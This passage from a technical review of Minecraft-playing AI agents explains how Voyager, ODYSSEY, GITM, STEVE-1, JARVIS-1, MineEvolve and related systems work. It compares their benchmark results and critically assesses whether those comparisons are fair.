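- a search script that sweeps the land in 20-by-20 squares, or digs tunnels underground, until the target is visible;
- scripts for digging down to a chosen depth and returning to the surface;
- scripts that hit a block or creature until it breaks or dies, and then pick up what it drops;
- single commands for crafting, smelting and equipping, with no need to walk back to a crafting table or furnace;
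- scripts for using a tool on an object and for building from a ready-made blueprint;
- a message after each action giving the result, the reason for any failure and the change in inventory;
- a block-breaking speed and an attack strength of 100.

If that value multiplies the normal breaking speed, as the same setting does in Plan4MC, a block of iron ore breaks in one step instead of 23.

### Which comparisons are fair

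The three papers seem to invite a ranking, especially because all of them report on iron pickaxes:

| | DEPS | Plan4MC | GITM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What orders the sub-goals | Codex, during the game | Search over a corrected graph | Recursion over recipes, with GPT-3.5 |
| What moves the player | Trained network | Trained networks | Scripts |
| Items at the start | An axe | Several tools | None |
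| Block breaking | No speed-up reported | 10 times faster for ores | Speed set to 100 |
| Time for an iron pickaxe | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Iron pickaxe | 10% | 17% | 95% |
| Diamond | 0.59% | Not attempted | 67.5% |

The methods differ in almost every row of the table, so the last two rows cannot show which one plans best. Zhu and colleagues report that GITM beat VPT by 47.5 percentage points at obtaining diamonds, and they take this as evidence against reinforcement learning. They limited GITM to ten minutes to make the comparison fair, but VPT, unlike GITM, played with the screen, mouse and keyboard that a person would use, so the two agents were hardly doing the same task.

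The comparison of tech-tree coverage, 262 items for GITM against 69 for DEPS, is also flawed because Wang and colleagues tested DEPS on only 71 tasks, so it could not have scored much higher.

One experiment in *Ghost in the Minecraft* comes closer to isolating the effect of the interface. Zhu and colleagues gave the sub-goals from GITM's decomposer to the trained controller from DEPS. The controller made a stone pickaxe in 30% of games and never made an iron one, while the complete GITM made an iron pickaxe in 95%. The full system also had GITM's planner, feedback and memory, so the difference is not due to the scripts alone. Without feedback, reference text or memory, GITM's decomposer, planner and scripts made an iron pickaxe in only 2.5% of games.

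Comparisons within a paper are much safer because the interface stays the same. Wang and colleagues kept the controller fixed and nearly doubled the average success rate by changing how the agent plans. Plan4MC's search scored 26.7% on iron items, while ChatGPT scored 3% with the same skills. Adding decomposition, feedback, reference text and memory to the same scripts raised GITM's success rate on diamonds from zero to 67.5%. These results are good evidence that language models of 2023 needed help to keep a long chain of steps in order.

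Two later papers tested DEPS again with a screen, mouse and keyboard, and found much the same weakness. In *JARVIS-1* (2023), DEPS succeeded in 2.4% of attempts at a group of seven diamond tasks, while three other planners succeeded in 0 to 1%. *Optimus-1* (2024) reports 0.6% for DEPS on its own diamond tasks, even though DEPS started with tools and the paper's own agent started with nothing. Ten human volunteers succeeded in 17% of attempts at those tasks. GITM's diamond rate is about four times the volunteers' rate, but its planner was GPT-3.5, so faster digging and scripted movement are a much more likely reason than better planning.

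## Language models that write bot programs: Mineflayer and Voyager, 2023 to 2025

DEPS, Plan4MC and GITM could only choose among skills that existed before the game began. An agent that writes programs can make a new skill during the game, such as fishing or filling a bucket, and keep it for later. Most agents of this kind control the game through the Mineflayer library. Mineflayer handles much of the gameplay itself, so the agents' results are hard to judge without knowing what it does.

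### How Mineflayer plays without a screen

A Minecraft world runs on a server, and each person connects to it with a client, which draws the world and sends the person's actions to the server. Mineflayer replaces the client. It logs in under a player name and exchanges the same kinds of network messages, but it does not draw the world. According to PrismarineJS's *Mineflayer* documentation, separate modules decode the messages, store the terrain and simulate physics. Users who want to watch the bot have to install an additional viewer.

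The server sends the terrain around the player in large pieces called chunks, which include the blocks inside hills. An ordinary client also receives these hidden blocks but does not show them. A program can use Mineflayer to read the type of block at any loaded position, the creatures nearby, the time of day, and the player's position, health and inventory. It can also perform actions such as digging, placing a block, crafting, attacking, eating and opening a chest.

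*LoopNav* (2025) explains that Mineflayer simulates the player's motion, calculates the new position, and sends the server the coordinates and the direction of view. A bot faces a block by calculating the direction instead of moving a mouse, so its view can swing round almost at once. *LoopNav* is a benchmark that needed smooth video, so it had to limit turning to 0.1 radians, about six degrees, per time step.

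### Pathfinding

Mineflayer alone can hold down the "forward" key but does not plan a route. Most agents add a plugin for that. Its documentation, *Mineflayer-pathfinder*, says that it uses A*, a standard search method that treats each place the player could stand as a point and each possible move as a link with a cost. For every point n that it reaches, the search computes

```
f(n) = g(n) + h(n)
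```

where g is the cost of the cheapest route found so far from the start to n, and h is an estimate of the cost still to come. The search always continues from the point with the lowest f. As long as h never exceeds the true remaining cost, the route it finds is the cheapest one.

Besides walking, the plugin can by default sprint, swim, jump over gaps, drop up to four blocks, dig through obstacles, and place blocks to make a bridge or a pillar. If walking around a wall has a path cost of 14 and digging through it has a path cost of 9, the player digs. The default settings also rule out some dangerous moves, such as breaking a block that touches water or lava or has sand above it. If the terrain changes on the way, the plugin computes a new route. It cannot climb ladders, and its option for opening fence gates is unreliable and off by default.

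A program can also give the plugin many destinations at once, such as every oak log in the loaded terrain, and the player goes to whichever is easiest to reach. DEPS needed a trained network to make a similar estimate from the screen image.

The plugin calculates distances, avoids obstacles, gets the player out of holes and lines the player up with a block. The language model still has to choose where to search when the target is not in the loaded terrain, and what shape to build.

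### A short program

This program joins a server and breaks one oak log:

```js
 1  const mineflayer = require('mineflayer')
 2  const { pathfinder, goals } = require('mineflayer-pathfinder')
 3  const bot = mineflayer.createBot({ host: 'localhost', username: 'Woodcutter' })
 4  bot.loadPlugin(pathfinder)
 5  bot.once('spawn', async () => {
 6    await bot.waitForChunksToLoad()
 7    const oak = bot.registry.blocksByName.oak_log.id
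 8    const log = bot.findBlock({ matching: oak, maxDistance: 32 })
 9    if (!log) return bot.chat('No oak within 32 blocks.')
10    const p = log.position
11    await bot.pathfinder.goto(new goals.GoalGetToBlock(p.x, p.y, p.z))
12    await bot.dig(log)
13    bot.chat('Broke one oak log.')
14  })
```

- Lines 1 to 4 load the library and the plugin, connect to a server on the same computer, and attach the plugin to the bot.
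- Line 5 waits for the player to appear in the world, and line 6 waits for the surrounding terrain to arrive.
- Line 7 looks up the number that stands for oak logs. Line 8 searches for the nearest one within 32 blocks, whether or not it is in view.
- Line 9 stops the program with a message if there is none.
- Lines 10 and 11 walk the player to a spot next to the log.
- Line 12 breaks the log with whatever the player is holding.
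- Line 13 writes a message in the game's chat. The message is true, but the program has not checked that the player picked the log up.

The word `await` makes the program wait for an action to finish. Without it on line 11, the player would start digging while still walking. In Yuan and colleagues' OpenKAGE experiments, a call without `await` could keep running after the agent had moved on to its next step.

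A language-model agent usually writes only lines 7 to 13, because its harness (the software around the model) keeps the bot connected. One decision by the model can cover a lot of play. In the run by Faldor and colleagues, half the programs ran for longer than 33.5 seconds. A program can also repeat an action, check the inventory before choosing what to do, and call an earlier program.

### Voyager's loop

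Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *VOYAGER*, had GPT-4 write such programs and save the ones that worked. (This is Guanzhi Wang, who also worked on MineDojo, not the Wang of DEPS.) They followed a 2022 project by Volum and others in which Codex wrote Mineflayer programs with a person's help. Voyager was to do without the person, and it has no goal except to discover as many different things as possible. Its loop goes as follows:

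1. The curriculum, a prompt to GPT-4, proposes one task, such as "Mine 3 wood logs".
2. GPT-3.5 writes general advice on the task, and the harness uses it to retrieve the five most relevant programs from the skill library.
3. GPT-4 receives the task, the advice, the five programs and the agent's current state, and writes a JavaScript function.
4. Mineflayer runs the function, while the harness records the chat messages, any error and the new state of the game.
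5. The critic, another prompt to GPT-4, judges whether the agent completed the task. If not, it suggests what to do.
6. After a failure, GPT-4 gets its old code along with the feedback and tries again. After four programs without success, the task goes on a list of failures and the curriculum proposes another.
7. After a success, the program goes into the skill library, and the loop starts again.

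Wang and colleagues measure speed in prompting iterations, each of which is one round of writing and running a program. An agent with 160 iterations can therefore attempt at least 40 tasks, and more if some succeed early.

The curriculum prompt lists the inventory, the surroundings, and the tasks that the agent has completed or failed. It includes instructions to propose tasks that are new but not too hard, so a player in a desert should collect sand and cactus before looking for iron. Voyager adds health, hunger and the time of day to the prompt only after the agent has completed 15 tasks. From then on, it also has GPT-3.5 write five to ten questions about the current situation and answer them, using a wiki if necessary.

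The instructions also rule out building, placing, planting and trading, because the critic cannot check these from the player's status. Voyager received no pictures, since outside developers could send GPT-4 only text at the time. It built a house and a Nether portal only when people looked at the result and gave it corrections, or broke the work into small steps. VoyagerVision, a later version, uses screenshots to check what it has built.

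### The primitives people wrote

Wang and colleagues told GPT-4 not to call `bot.dig`, `bot.craft` or `bot.attack` directly. It had to use these action primitives instead:

| Primitive | What it does |
|---|---|
| `exploreUntil` | Travels in a chosen direction until a condition holds or time runs out |
| `mineBlock` | Finds blocks of one type within 32 blocks, goes to them, breaks them and collects what falls |
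| `craftItem` | Walks to a crafting table within 32 blocks and crafts an item |
| `placeItem` | Finds a neighbouring block to build against, walks there and places the item |
| `smeltItem` | Walks to a furnace, loads it, waits, and takes out the result |
| `killMob` | Attacks the nearest creature of one kind and collects what it drops |
| `getItemFromChest` | Walks to a chest and takes items from it |
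| `depositItemIntoChest` | Walks to a chest and puts items into it |
| `checkItemInsideChest` | Walks to a chest and looks at its contents |

GPT-4 could also use some of Mineflayer's own functions, including those for walking to a position, equipping an item, eating, sleeping and fishing.

These routines do much of what the scripts in GITM did. `mineBlock` also uses privileged state, which lets it find ore behind solid rock. The instructions limit GPT-4's own searches to the same 32 blocks, with the words "Do not cheat".

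The primitives also help with recipes. When `craftItem` fails, it reports what is missing, for example two more planks for a batch of sticks. DEPS had relied on a language model to identify what was missing.

Later researchers adopted this interface. *Orak* reuses Voyager's primitives for its Minecraft tasks, and *LogicGuard* (2025) has a similar set in which `mineBlock` mines one block at a time. Mineflayer's documentation lists Voyager and MINDcraft among the projects that use it. The Gemini 4 Argon agents of 2026 wrote their own helper functions instead.

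### Three kinds of feedback

GPT-4 seldom wrote a correct program at the first attempt. Voyager gives it three kinds of feedback for the next one:

- **Messages from the game.** The primitives write their progress and problems in the chat. In one example, GPT-4 learned that it lacked sticks for a stone shovel and planks for the sticks, and added code to collect wood.
- **Errors from the program.** GPT-4 once tried to craft an "acacia axe". The error said that no such item exists, so it changed the program to make a wooden axe from acacia planks.
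- **The critic's verdict.** The critic compares the task with the agent's state after the program has run, and explains what is missing.

The critic means that people don't have to write a test for every task the curriculum might generate, but it can pass a task that the agent hasn't completed. It receives the final inventory but not the earlier one. In one example in its instructions, rotten flesh counts as proof that the player killed a zombie, though the flesh could be left over from a previous fight. In another, a full hunger bar counts as proof that the player has eaten, though the player might not have been hungry to begin with. Wang and colleagues also report that the critic sometimes made the opposite mistake, not accepting string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider.

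### The skill library

When a program passes, GPT-3.5 describes it in at most six sentences. Another model turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The library stores the embedding with the program. For a new task, Voyager makes an embedding of GPT-3.5's advice and the latest feedback, and retrieves the five programs whose embeddings are closest to it. In a test on 309 samples, the right program ranked first 80.2% of the time and in the top five 96.5% of the time.

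GPT-4 can call a retrieved program or use it as an example for writing a new one. Saving programs also avoids the forgetting that Baker and colleagues had to prevent in VPT, because a stored program does not change when the agent writes another.

A skill in the library may never have been correct. Wang and colleagues print five of the skills, and one of them, `craftWoodenPlanks`, contains a bug. The function checks the inventory for a log and, if there is none, mines one. But it does not check the inventory again, so it tries to craft planks from a type of wood that it never identified. The program works only if the player already has a log, and the critic presumably approved it for the library after it succeeded in that one situation.

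GPT-4 is instructed to write generic functions that other programs can reuse, but some of the printed skills are quite specific, such as `catchFiveFishSafely` and `mineTenCobbledDeepslateBelowY0`. These may be more useful to GPT-4 as examples than as functions to call in new programs.

### What Voyager achieved

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three general methods for language-model agents, which they adapted to Minecraft. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting. Reflexion adds a step in which the model reviews its mistakes. AutoGPT splits a large goal into smaller ones. They ran each method three times, with 160 prompting iterations per run and the goal of collecting as many kinds of item as possible.

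Voyager collected 63 kinds of item on average, with fairly steady results of 63, 58 and 67 across its three runs. AutoGPT collected 11, 22 and 25, Reflexion collected 5 each time, and ReAct collected between 2 and 4. Voyager also travelled 2.3 times as far as the other agents.

The next table shows how many iterations each agent needed to make its first tool of each material.

| Agent | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
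|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 92 ± 72 | 94 ± 72 | 135 ± 103 | Never |
| Voyager without its skill library | 7 ± 2 | 9 ± 4 | 29 ± 11 | Never |
| Voyager | 6 ± 2 | 11 ± 2 | 21 ± 7 | 102, in one run of three |

ReAct and Reflexion made no tools. The Voyager paper's summary says that Voyager reached milestones up to 15.3 times faster than earlier methods. That number is AutoGPT's 92 iterations for a wooden tool divided by Voyager's 6, and AutoGPT's results varied enormously. They are also hard to reconcile with the paper's records, because the table shows AutoGPT making an iron tool in all three runs, but the list of items from one run includes no tools.

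Several conditions made the game easier than usual. A player who died kept the whole inventory and came back nearby, so dying set the player back very little. The harness also picked up the crafting table and furnace after each program. GPT-4 still made mistakes, such as trying to burn cobblestone as fuel and proposing to craft a copper sword, which Minecraft did not have in 2023.

Wang and colleagues did not compare Voyager's performance directly with that of agents that see the screen and use low-level controls. They say the comparison would not be "apple-to-apple" because Voyager relies on Mineflayer's high-level functions. They wanted to find out how far GPT-4 could keep learning and were not trying to solve vision or motor control.

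### Removing the parts one at a time

Wang and colleagues tested six parts of Voyager by removing or replacing each one and counting the items collected:

| Part | What they changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Curriculum | Random tasks | 93% fewer items |
| Curriculum | A fixed list of ten steps to a diamond | Fewer items |
| Skill library | Removed | Progress levelled off in the later stages |
| Messages from the game | Removed | Fewer items |
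| Program errors | Removed | Fewer items |
| Critic | Removed | 73% fewer items |
| GPT-4 as programmer | GPT-3.5 wrote the code | Voyager with GPT-4 found 5.7 times as many items |

The curriculum seems to matter most, but the two curricula tested in its place were weak. The random one drew from 101 items that Voyager had found in its own runs, so it could set a diamond sword as the task before the agent had any wood. The fixed list ended with a diamond and had nothing to lead the agent to fish, sheep or copper, so it was bound to do badly on a count of different items. These tests show that the order of tasks matters, but not that GPT-4 orders them better than a person trying to collect a variety of items would.

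The 73% drop without the critic also has two causes. The agent loses feedback on what went wrong, and it loses the signal to stop. Some of the drop therefore came from repeating finished work. Without the critic, Voyager wrote four programs for every task, even if the first had worked, which limited it to 40 tasks in 160 iterations.

The comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 is the clearest evidence of how much the language model itself contributes. Both versions used the same primitives and had GPT-4 choose the tasks and judge the results, so only the model writing the code differed. The agent found 63 kinds of item when GPT-4 wrote the code and about 11 when GPT-3.5 did, which shows that the ready-made actions alone were not enough to reach the higher count.

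### Does the skill library help?

Voyager's best-known feature is its skill library, but the evidence that the library helps is weaker than the evidence for the critic or for GPT-4. In the tool tests, Voyager made wooden and stone tools about equally fast with and without the library. It made an iron tool in 21 iterations with the library and 29 without, a difference within the spread between runs. Only the full version made a diamond tool, and it did so in one of three runs. If the library made no difference and one of the six runs succeeded by luck, there would be a 50% chance that it was a run of the full version.

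In the next, more direct test, Wang and colleagues put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it one of four goals. It had three tries at each goal, with up to 50 iterations per try. GPT-4 divided each goal into steps, and the skill library came from Voyager's earlier play.

| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 3 of 3, in 19 iterations | 3 of 3, in 18 | 3 of 3, in 21 | 3 of 3, in 18 |
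| Voyager without the library | 2 of 3, in 36 | 3 of 3, in 30 | 3 of 3, in 27 | 3 of 3, in 26 |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 1 of 3, in 39 | 1 of 3, in 30 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3, in 30 |
| AutoGPT | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Without the library, Voyager still reached three of the goals every time and made the diamond pickaxe in two tries out of three, but it was slower. The library saved between 6 and 17 iterations per goal, or 22% to 47%. With three tries each, the size of the saving is uncertain, but Voyager needed fewer iterations with the library for all four goals.

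Adding up the tries shows how much the rest of Voyager contributed:

| | Without the library | With the library |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 0 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Voyager | 11 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Both agents used GPT-4 to plan and write code, and both received chat messages and program errors. The main remaining difference was the critic. AutoGPT treated a step as complete if the program ran without an error, so it could move on to smelting iron it had never mined. Checking the result apparently helped much more than keeping a store of old programs.

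Voyager's exploration runs mostly measured how soon its curriculum turned to diamonds, and are weaker evidence of whether it could get them. It made a diamond tool in only one of the three runs, after 102 iterations. When a diamond pickaxe was the goal, it succeeded every time, in about 19 iterations. It already had its library by then, but the version without one still succeeded in two of three attempts, in 36 iterations.

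### ODYSSEY: a larger library for a smaller model

GPT-4 cost 15 times as much as GPT-3.5. In *ODYSSEY* (2025), Liu, Li and colleagues tried to get good play from cheaper open models by giving them many more ready-made skills. Their library has 40 primitive skills, compared with the 18 they count in Voyager. Eight of the 40 deal with positions and directions, which Voyager's do not. The library also has 183 compositional skills, which are longer programs such as `mineDiamond` and `craftIronPickaxe`.

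Each compositional skill checks for the items it needs and calls other skills to get any that are missing. If the player has no iron pickaxe, `mineDiamond` calls `craftIronPickaxe`, which calls the skills for any missing materials, and so on down to wood. The language model does not have to order these steps, so it plans in larger units. It chooses a skill for each sub-goal from the five closest matches and reviews the outcome. Its critic receives the inventory from before and after each action, which avoids the problem of the leftover rotten flesh.

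Liu and colleagues also used GPT-3.5 to turn pages from the Minecraft Wiki into more than 390,000 questions and answers. They fine-tuned the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3 on this data and called the resulting models MineMA.

They tested the library on five basic tasks, with 120 runs of each:

| Task | Average time | Success within 5 minutes | Success within 10 minutes |
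|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting table | 0.6 minutes | 99.2% | 100% |
| Wooden tool | 1.0 minutes | 99.2% | 100% |
| Stone tool | 1.5 minutes | 97.5% | 100% |
| Iron tool | 4.4 minutes | 76.7% | 100% |
| Diamond | 6.5 minutes | 21.7% | 92.5% |

In *ODYSSEY*, 92.5% of runs found a diamond within ten minutes, well above GITM's rate for the same time, and all found one within 15. But these results are evidence about the library rather than the model's planning, because its programs already contain the whole tech tree. Liu and colleagues similarly criticise the diamond task for testing little more than the order of crafting steps.

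They therefore designed harder tasks that no single skill can complete. In one group the agent has to prepare equipment and defeat monsters, cook meat or raise animals. They compared the 8-billion-parameter MineMA with the original Llama 3, using the same library, and with Voyager running on GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model. Over all 13 tasks, the totals are:

| Agent | Successes |
|---|---|
| ODYSSEY with MineMA | 72 of 104 (69%) |
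| ODYSSEY with the original Llama 3 | 43 of 104 (41%) |
| Voyager with GPT-4o-mini | 24 of 39 (62%) |

The training on wiki questions clearly helped. MineMA's lead over Voyager is small and could easily be chance, since Voyager had three tries per task. Against three zombies at once, Voyager won two fights out of three and MineMA one out of eight. The larger library helped more reliably with reducing calls to the model than with winning fights. In successful fights, MineMA needed between 9 and 15 calls on average, depending on the monster, while Voyager needed between 19 and 100.

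Liu and colleagues did not run Voyager with GPT-4, because they estimated that each experiment would cost thousands of dollars. They still describe their agent's performance as comparable to Voyager with GPT-4. Their experiments cannot establish that, because Voyager performed much worse when a weaker model wrote its code.

Without the library, the 8-billion-parameter model could rarely write a program that ran, so a model of that size needed the finished skills to play at all. GPT-4 had managed with nine primitives and the code it wrote itself.

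Even with a good skill library, some models did much better than others. Liu and colleagues gave five models the same skills and five tries at each of eight farming tasks, such as shearing a sheep or making sugar. GPT-4o succeeded in 36 of 40 tries, the larger MineMA in 31 and the smaller MineMA in 24. Qwen2-7B and Baichuan2-7B, two other open models about the size of the smaller MineMA, succeeded in 11 and 5. Most of the individual steps were already programmed, and the models differed in how well they chose among them as the situation changed.

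## Agents that see the screen and press keys, 2023 to 2026

Mineflayer found trees and aimed at blocks for Voyager and ODYSSEY, so they never had to work from an image of the game. Other researchers kept VPT's screen, keyboard and mouse, and looked for ways for a language model to direct the player. An agent that can play Minecraft this way might also learn to play other games, most of which have no library like Mineflayer.

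### Twenty decisions a second

*Completion at the Boundary (CaB)* (2026) describes a typical version of this interface. The agent acts 20 times a second, each time choosing which of 20 buttons to hold and how far to move the mouse. The buttons alone allow about a million combinations (2<sup>20</sup>), most of them pointless. The software sorts mouse movements into bins that are narrow for small movements and wide for large ones, so the agent can turn quickly and place a cursor precisely. The same mouse movement turns the player's view in the open world and moves the cursor when a menu is open.

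Language models are too slow to make these choices one by one. In the five seconds a model might take to reply, the game advances 100 steps. A sub-goal such as "mine the iron ore" also doesn't specify how far to turn or when to release the button. The screen shows only what is in front of the player, so the agent has to remember the cave or crafting table it has walked away from. In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, the computer scientist Julian Togelius calls playing in real time from visual input alone "hard mode".

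Most designs therefore pair a planner with a trained controller, as DEPS did. The controller has to follow each sub-goal, which the original VPT could not do.

### STEVE-1: instructions for VPT

Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023), in *STEVE-1*, taught VPT to follow short written instructions. They had plenty of recorded play but almost no recordings with instructions attached. Their solution was to treat whatever happened in a recording as if it had been the goal:

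1. They picked random moments in a recording. MineCLIP, the network that Fan and colleagues had trained to match video with text, turned the 16 frames at each chosen moment into an embedding.
2. They trained VPT to predict the player's actions leading up to that moment, with the embedding as an extra input. The player may not have intended the outcome, but the actions did lead to it.
3. They trained a second, much smaller network to turn the embedding of a written instruction into the embedding of a video clip that shows it happening.

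Given the instruction "chop down a tree", the second network produces the embedding of a clip of tree-chopping, and the controller acts to bring about what the clip shows. The first two steps used 54 million frames, about a month of play, and needed no written labels. The third used 2,000 labelled clips, less than 30 minutes of play, and extra examples that MineCLIP and GPT-3.5 helped to create. The computing cost was $60.

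The trained controller still tended to ignore its instructions and do what players usually do. Lifshitz and colleagues corrected this with a trick from image generators. At each step the controller scores every action twice, with the goal and without it, and combines the scores:

```
score = (1 + λ) · score with goal − λ · score without goal
```

Suppose the goal raises the score of "attack" from 1 to 2. With λ = 3, the combined score is 4 × 2 − 3 × 1 = 5, so the goal now raises the score by 4 instead of 1. An action that scores the same with or without the goal keeps its score.

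STEVE-1 reliably completed 12 of 13 early-game tasks, most of them short, such as digging a hole or collecting seeds. It did much better at building and crafting when Lifshitz and colleagues gave it a series of instructions instead of one, which suggests that it needed something else to do the planning.

### MCU: testing one small skill at a time

It helps to know which skills a controller has before adding a planner. Each team had tested its agent on its own list of tasks, so *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023) provides a common list of 3,452 atomic tasks in 11 categories and 41 subcategories. An atomic task is a single goal, such as "mine stone", with no fixed tool, place or weather. OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the starting conditions for each test, and the software tries them in the game to catch errors. For mining diamonds, the player might start with an iron pickaxe and diamond ore nearby,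 so that the test measures mining rather than preparation.

The tasks can also be combined with words such as "and", "or" and "then", as in mining an oak log or grass with bare hands and then crafting sticks. MineExplorer, a later benchmark, draws its tasks from MCU.

Many of the tasks, such as decorating a cave, have no simple test of success, so GPT-4o grades a recording of each attempt. It first writes criteria for the task, then looks at one frame in every 30 and gives scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 for six qualities: progress, control, use of materials, efficiency, noticing errors and creativity.

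Zheng and colleagues report that these grades agree with human ratings 91.5% of the time. This figure is for choosing the better of two recordings, averaged over the six qualities, and it excludes pairs that the human judges called a tie or found equally bad. For task progress alone it is 84%. When GPT-4o graded single recordings, its progress scores had a correlation of 0.78 with human scores, close to the 0.83 between one person and another. It is a much better judge than MineCLIP, but on crafting tasks, where the important details are small, it scored only 62 out of 100 at picking the better recording. (These percentages are F1 scores, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.)

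The team tested four controllers on 35 tasks. One was GROOT, which receives a video of someone doing the task instead of a written instruction. The table gives average progress, recalculated from the individual task scores because some of the paper's averages do not match them.

| Kind of task | GROOT | STEVE-1 | VPT, imitation only | VPT, trained to get diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding places | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
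| Mining | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Crafting | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Combat | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Using tools and objects | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Building | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Combined tasks | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.34 |

All four agents were better at exploring than at building. The VPT model trained on the diamond task scored 0.90 at making a crafting table from scratch, a task it had practised over a million times. It scored zero at dyeing and shearing a sheep. All four agents were poor at detecting their own errors.

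Small changes in the surroundings greatly affected GROOT's performance. It scored 0.85 at sleeping in a bed directly in front of it on an empty plain, but 0.50 when the player and the bed were inside a furnished house, where it sometimes opened a chest or walked out of the door instead. Across six tasks with an easy and a hard version, its progress fell from 0.50 on the easy versions to 0.36 on the hard ones. A correct plan can therefore fail in new surroundings, even if the agent has carried out the same steps before.

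### JARVIS-1 and Optimus-1: remembering what worked

DEPS found mistakes in its plans when it tried to carry them out and failed. *JARVIS-1*, which shares several authors with DEPS, adds a memory of earlier games and a check of the plan before the agent acts.

MineCLIP first picks a sentence that fits the picture, for example one about sheep in an acacia plain. A GPT model receives this sentence along with the inventory and writes a plan. It then predicts the inventory after each step and corrects any step whose ingredients would be missing. This check matters most for mistakes that take a long time to undo, such as going underground without enough wood and having to climb back up. If a step still fails during play, the agent revises the plan as DEPS did.

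When a plan succeeds, JARVIS-1 stores it with the task and an image of the scene at the time. For a new task, the language model works backwards from the goal to the items it needs and looks up each one in memory. If several stored plans match, the agent picks the one whose image looks most like the current scene, so in a forest it is more likely to use a plan made in a forest. It can also set itself tasks and fill the memory by playing several games at once. None of this changes the language model's weights.

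JARVIS-1 completed over 200 tasks. It made a diamond pickaxe in 6% of games, and in 12.5% at best, compared with 2.5% for VPT. The fivefold improvement the paper reports matches the ratio of 12.5% to 2.5%. This comparison is fair only if both agents had the same amount of time, because VPT's games lasted ten minutes and JARVIS-1 did better the longer it played.

*Optimus-1* stores facts and experience separately. A graph records which items each item requires, and the planner uses it to order the sub-goals. The model therefore does not have to recall the recipes correctly, much as in Plan4MC. A pool holds summaries of past play, which a component called the reflector uses during the game to judge progress. Adding both kinds of memory made various language models two to six times as successful.

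### MineEvolve: storing failures as well

A memory of successful plans is little help to an agent that is stuck. The agent in *MineEvolve* (2026) also stores what it learns from failures, in four stages:

1. The monitor records the result of each sub-goal in fixed fields: success or failure, changes in the inventory and surroundings, the type of failure, and progress.
2. The inducer turns a run of successes into a skill, with its preconditions, steps and a test of whether it worked. It turns repeated failures into a remedy, which lists the warning signs and a repair.
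3. The curator merges similar entries and rejects any that conflict with what the agent already knows or are too vague to act on, such as "be more careful".
4. The adaptor gives the planner the relevant entries. After repeated failures it rewrites only the unfinished part of the plan.

The monitor also has to notice when the agent is busy but getting nowhere. It calculates progress p as a weighted sum:

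```
p = a · V/(ε₁ + V) + b · D/(ε₂ + D) + c · G
```

V measures changes in the player's position, D measures changes in the inventory, and G measures progress specific to the task, such as how far an item has smelted. Each fraction is 0 when nothing has changed and approaches 1 as the change grows. If p is below a threshold and the sub-goal is unfinished, the monitor marks the agent as stuck. An agent that keeps walking near ore without collecting any might then get a remedy that tells it to clear the blocks in the way or take another route.

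The paper compares MineEvolve with earlier planners on 70 tasks from MCU. The agent starts most of them with an empty inventory. The harder tasks involve iron, redstone, diamonds and armour. The table gives success rates with the weakest and strongest of the five language models tested.

| Agent | Easier tasks, GLM-4.7 | Harder tasks, GLM-4.7 | Easier tasks, GPT-5.5 | Harder tasks, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
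| DEPS | 56.6% | 8.8% | 61.3% | 11.9% |
| JARVIS-1 | 69.3% | 21.8% | 72.4% | 25.1% |
| Optimus-1 | 72.6% | 27.0% | 75.3% | 31.4% |
| Optimus-2 | 73.3% | 31.3% | 75.6% | 35.7% |
| MineEvolve | 73.0% | 32.1% | 77.0% | 40.2% |

All of these agents except Optimus-2 used STEVE-1 as their controller, with the same interface and the same limit on calls to the language model. This comparison is therefore much fairer than the one between DEPS, Plan4MC and GITM in their original papers. On the harder tasks, MineEvolve beat Optimus-1 by 9 percentage points with GPT-5.5 and by 5 points with GLM-4.7. Its lead over Optimus-2 with GLM-4.7 was less than a point.

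The harness made more difference than the language model. On the harder tasks, replacing GLM-4.7 with GPT-5.5 in MineEvolve raised success by 8 points, while keeping GPT-5.5 and replacing DEPS with MineEvolve raised it by 28. DEPS with the strongest model did worse than JARVIS-1 with the weakest. But *MineEvolve* gave these agents structured data about the state of the game as well as pictures, so the monitor did not have to read the inventory from the screen.

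### ROCKET-1, JARVIS-VLA and HiSTEVE

Text can be a poor way to instruct a controller. "Mine the iron ore" is ambiguous if three pieces are in view, and a controller may not respond to a phrase that was rare in its training. In ROCKET-1 (2025), a model that can interpret images marks the target object in the picture. The controller then approaches and hits whatever is marked, without needing its name.

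JARVIS-VLA (2025) is a vision-language-action model, a language model that receives images and instructions and is trained to output key presses and mouse movements instead of words, so it needs no separate controller. It is trained on questions about Minecraft and descriptions of screenshots before it is trained on recorded play, so it can recognize objects such as iron ore before it learns to mine them.

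In *HiSTEVE 1.0*, Tang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested both, along with their own agent, on 20 short tasks. Each percentage below is from 15 attempts.

| Agent | Mining | Killing | Crafting | Smelting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 20% | 13% | 0% | 7% |
| STEVE-1 | 20% | 13% | 0% | 7% |
| ROCKET-1 | 33% | 40% | 0% | 7% |
| JARVIS-VLA | 67% | 60% | 27% | 60% |
| HiSTEVE | 93% | 87% | 67% | 93% |

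Marking the target helped ROCKET-1 in fights and a little in mining, but not in crafting, where the agent has to drag several items into the right squares of a menu. STEVE-1 did no better than VPT, although it had completed nearly all the tasks in its own paper. Results on one set of short tasks therefore do not carry over well to another.

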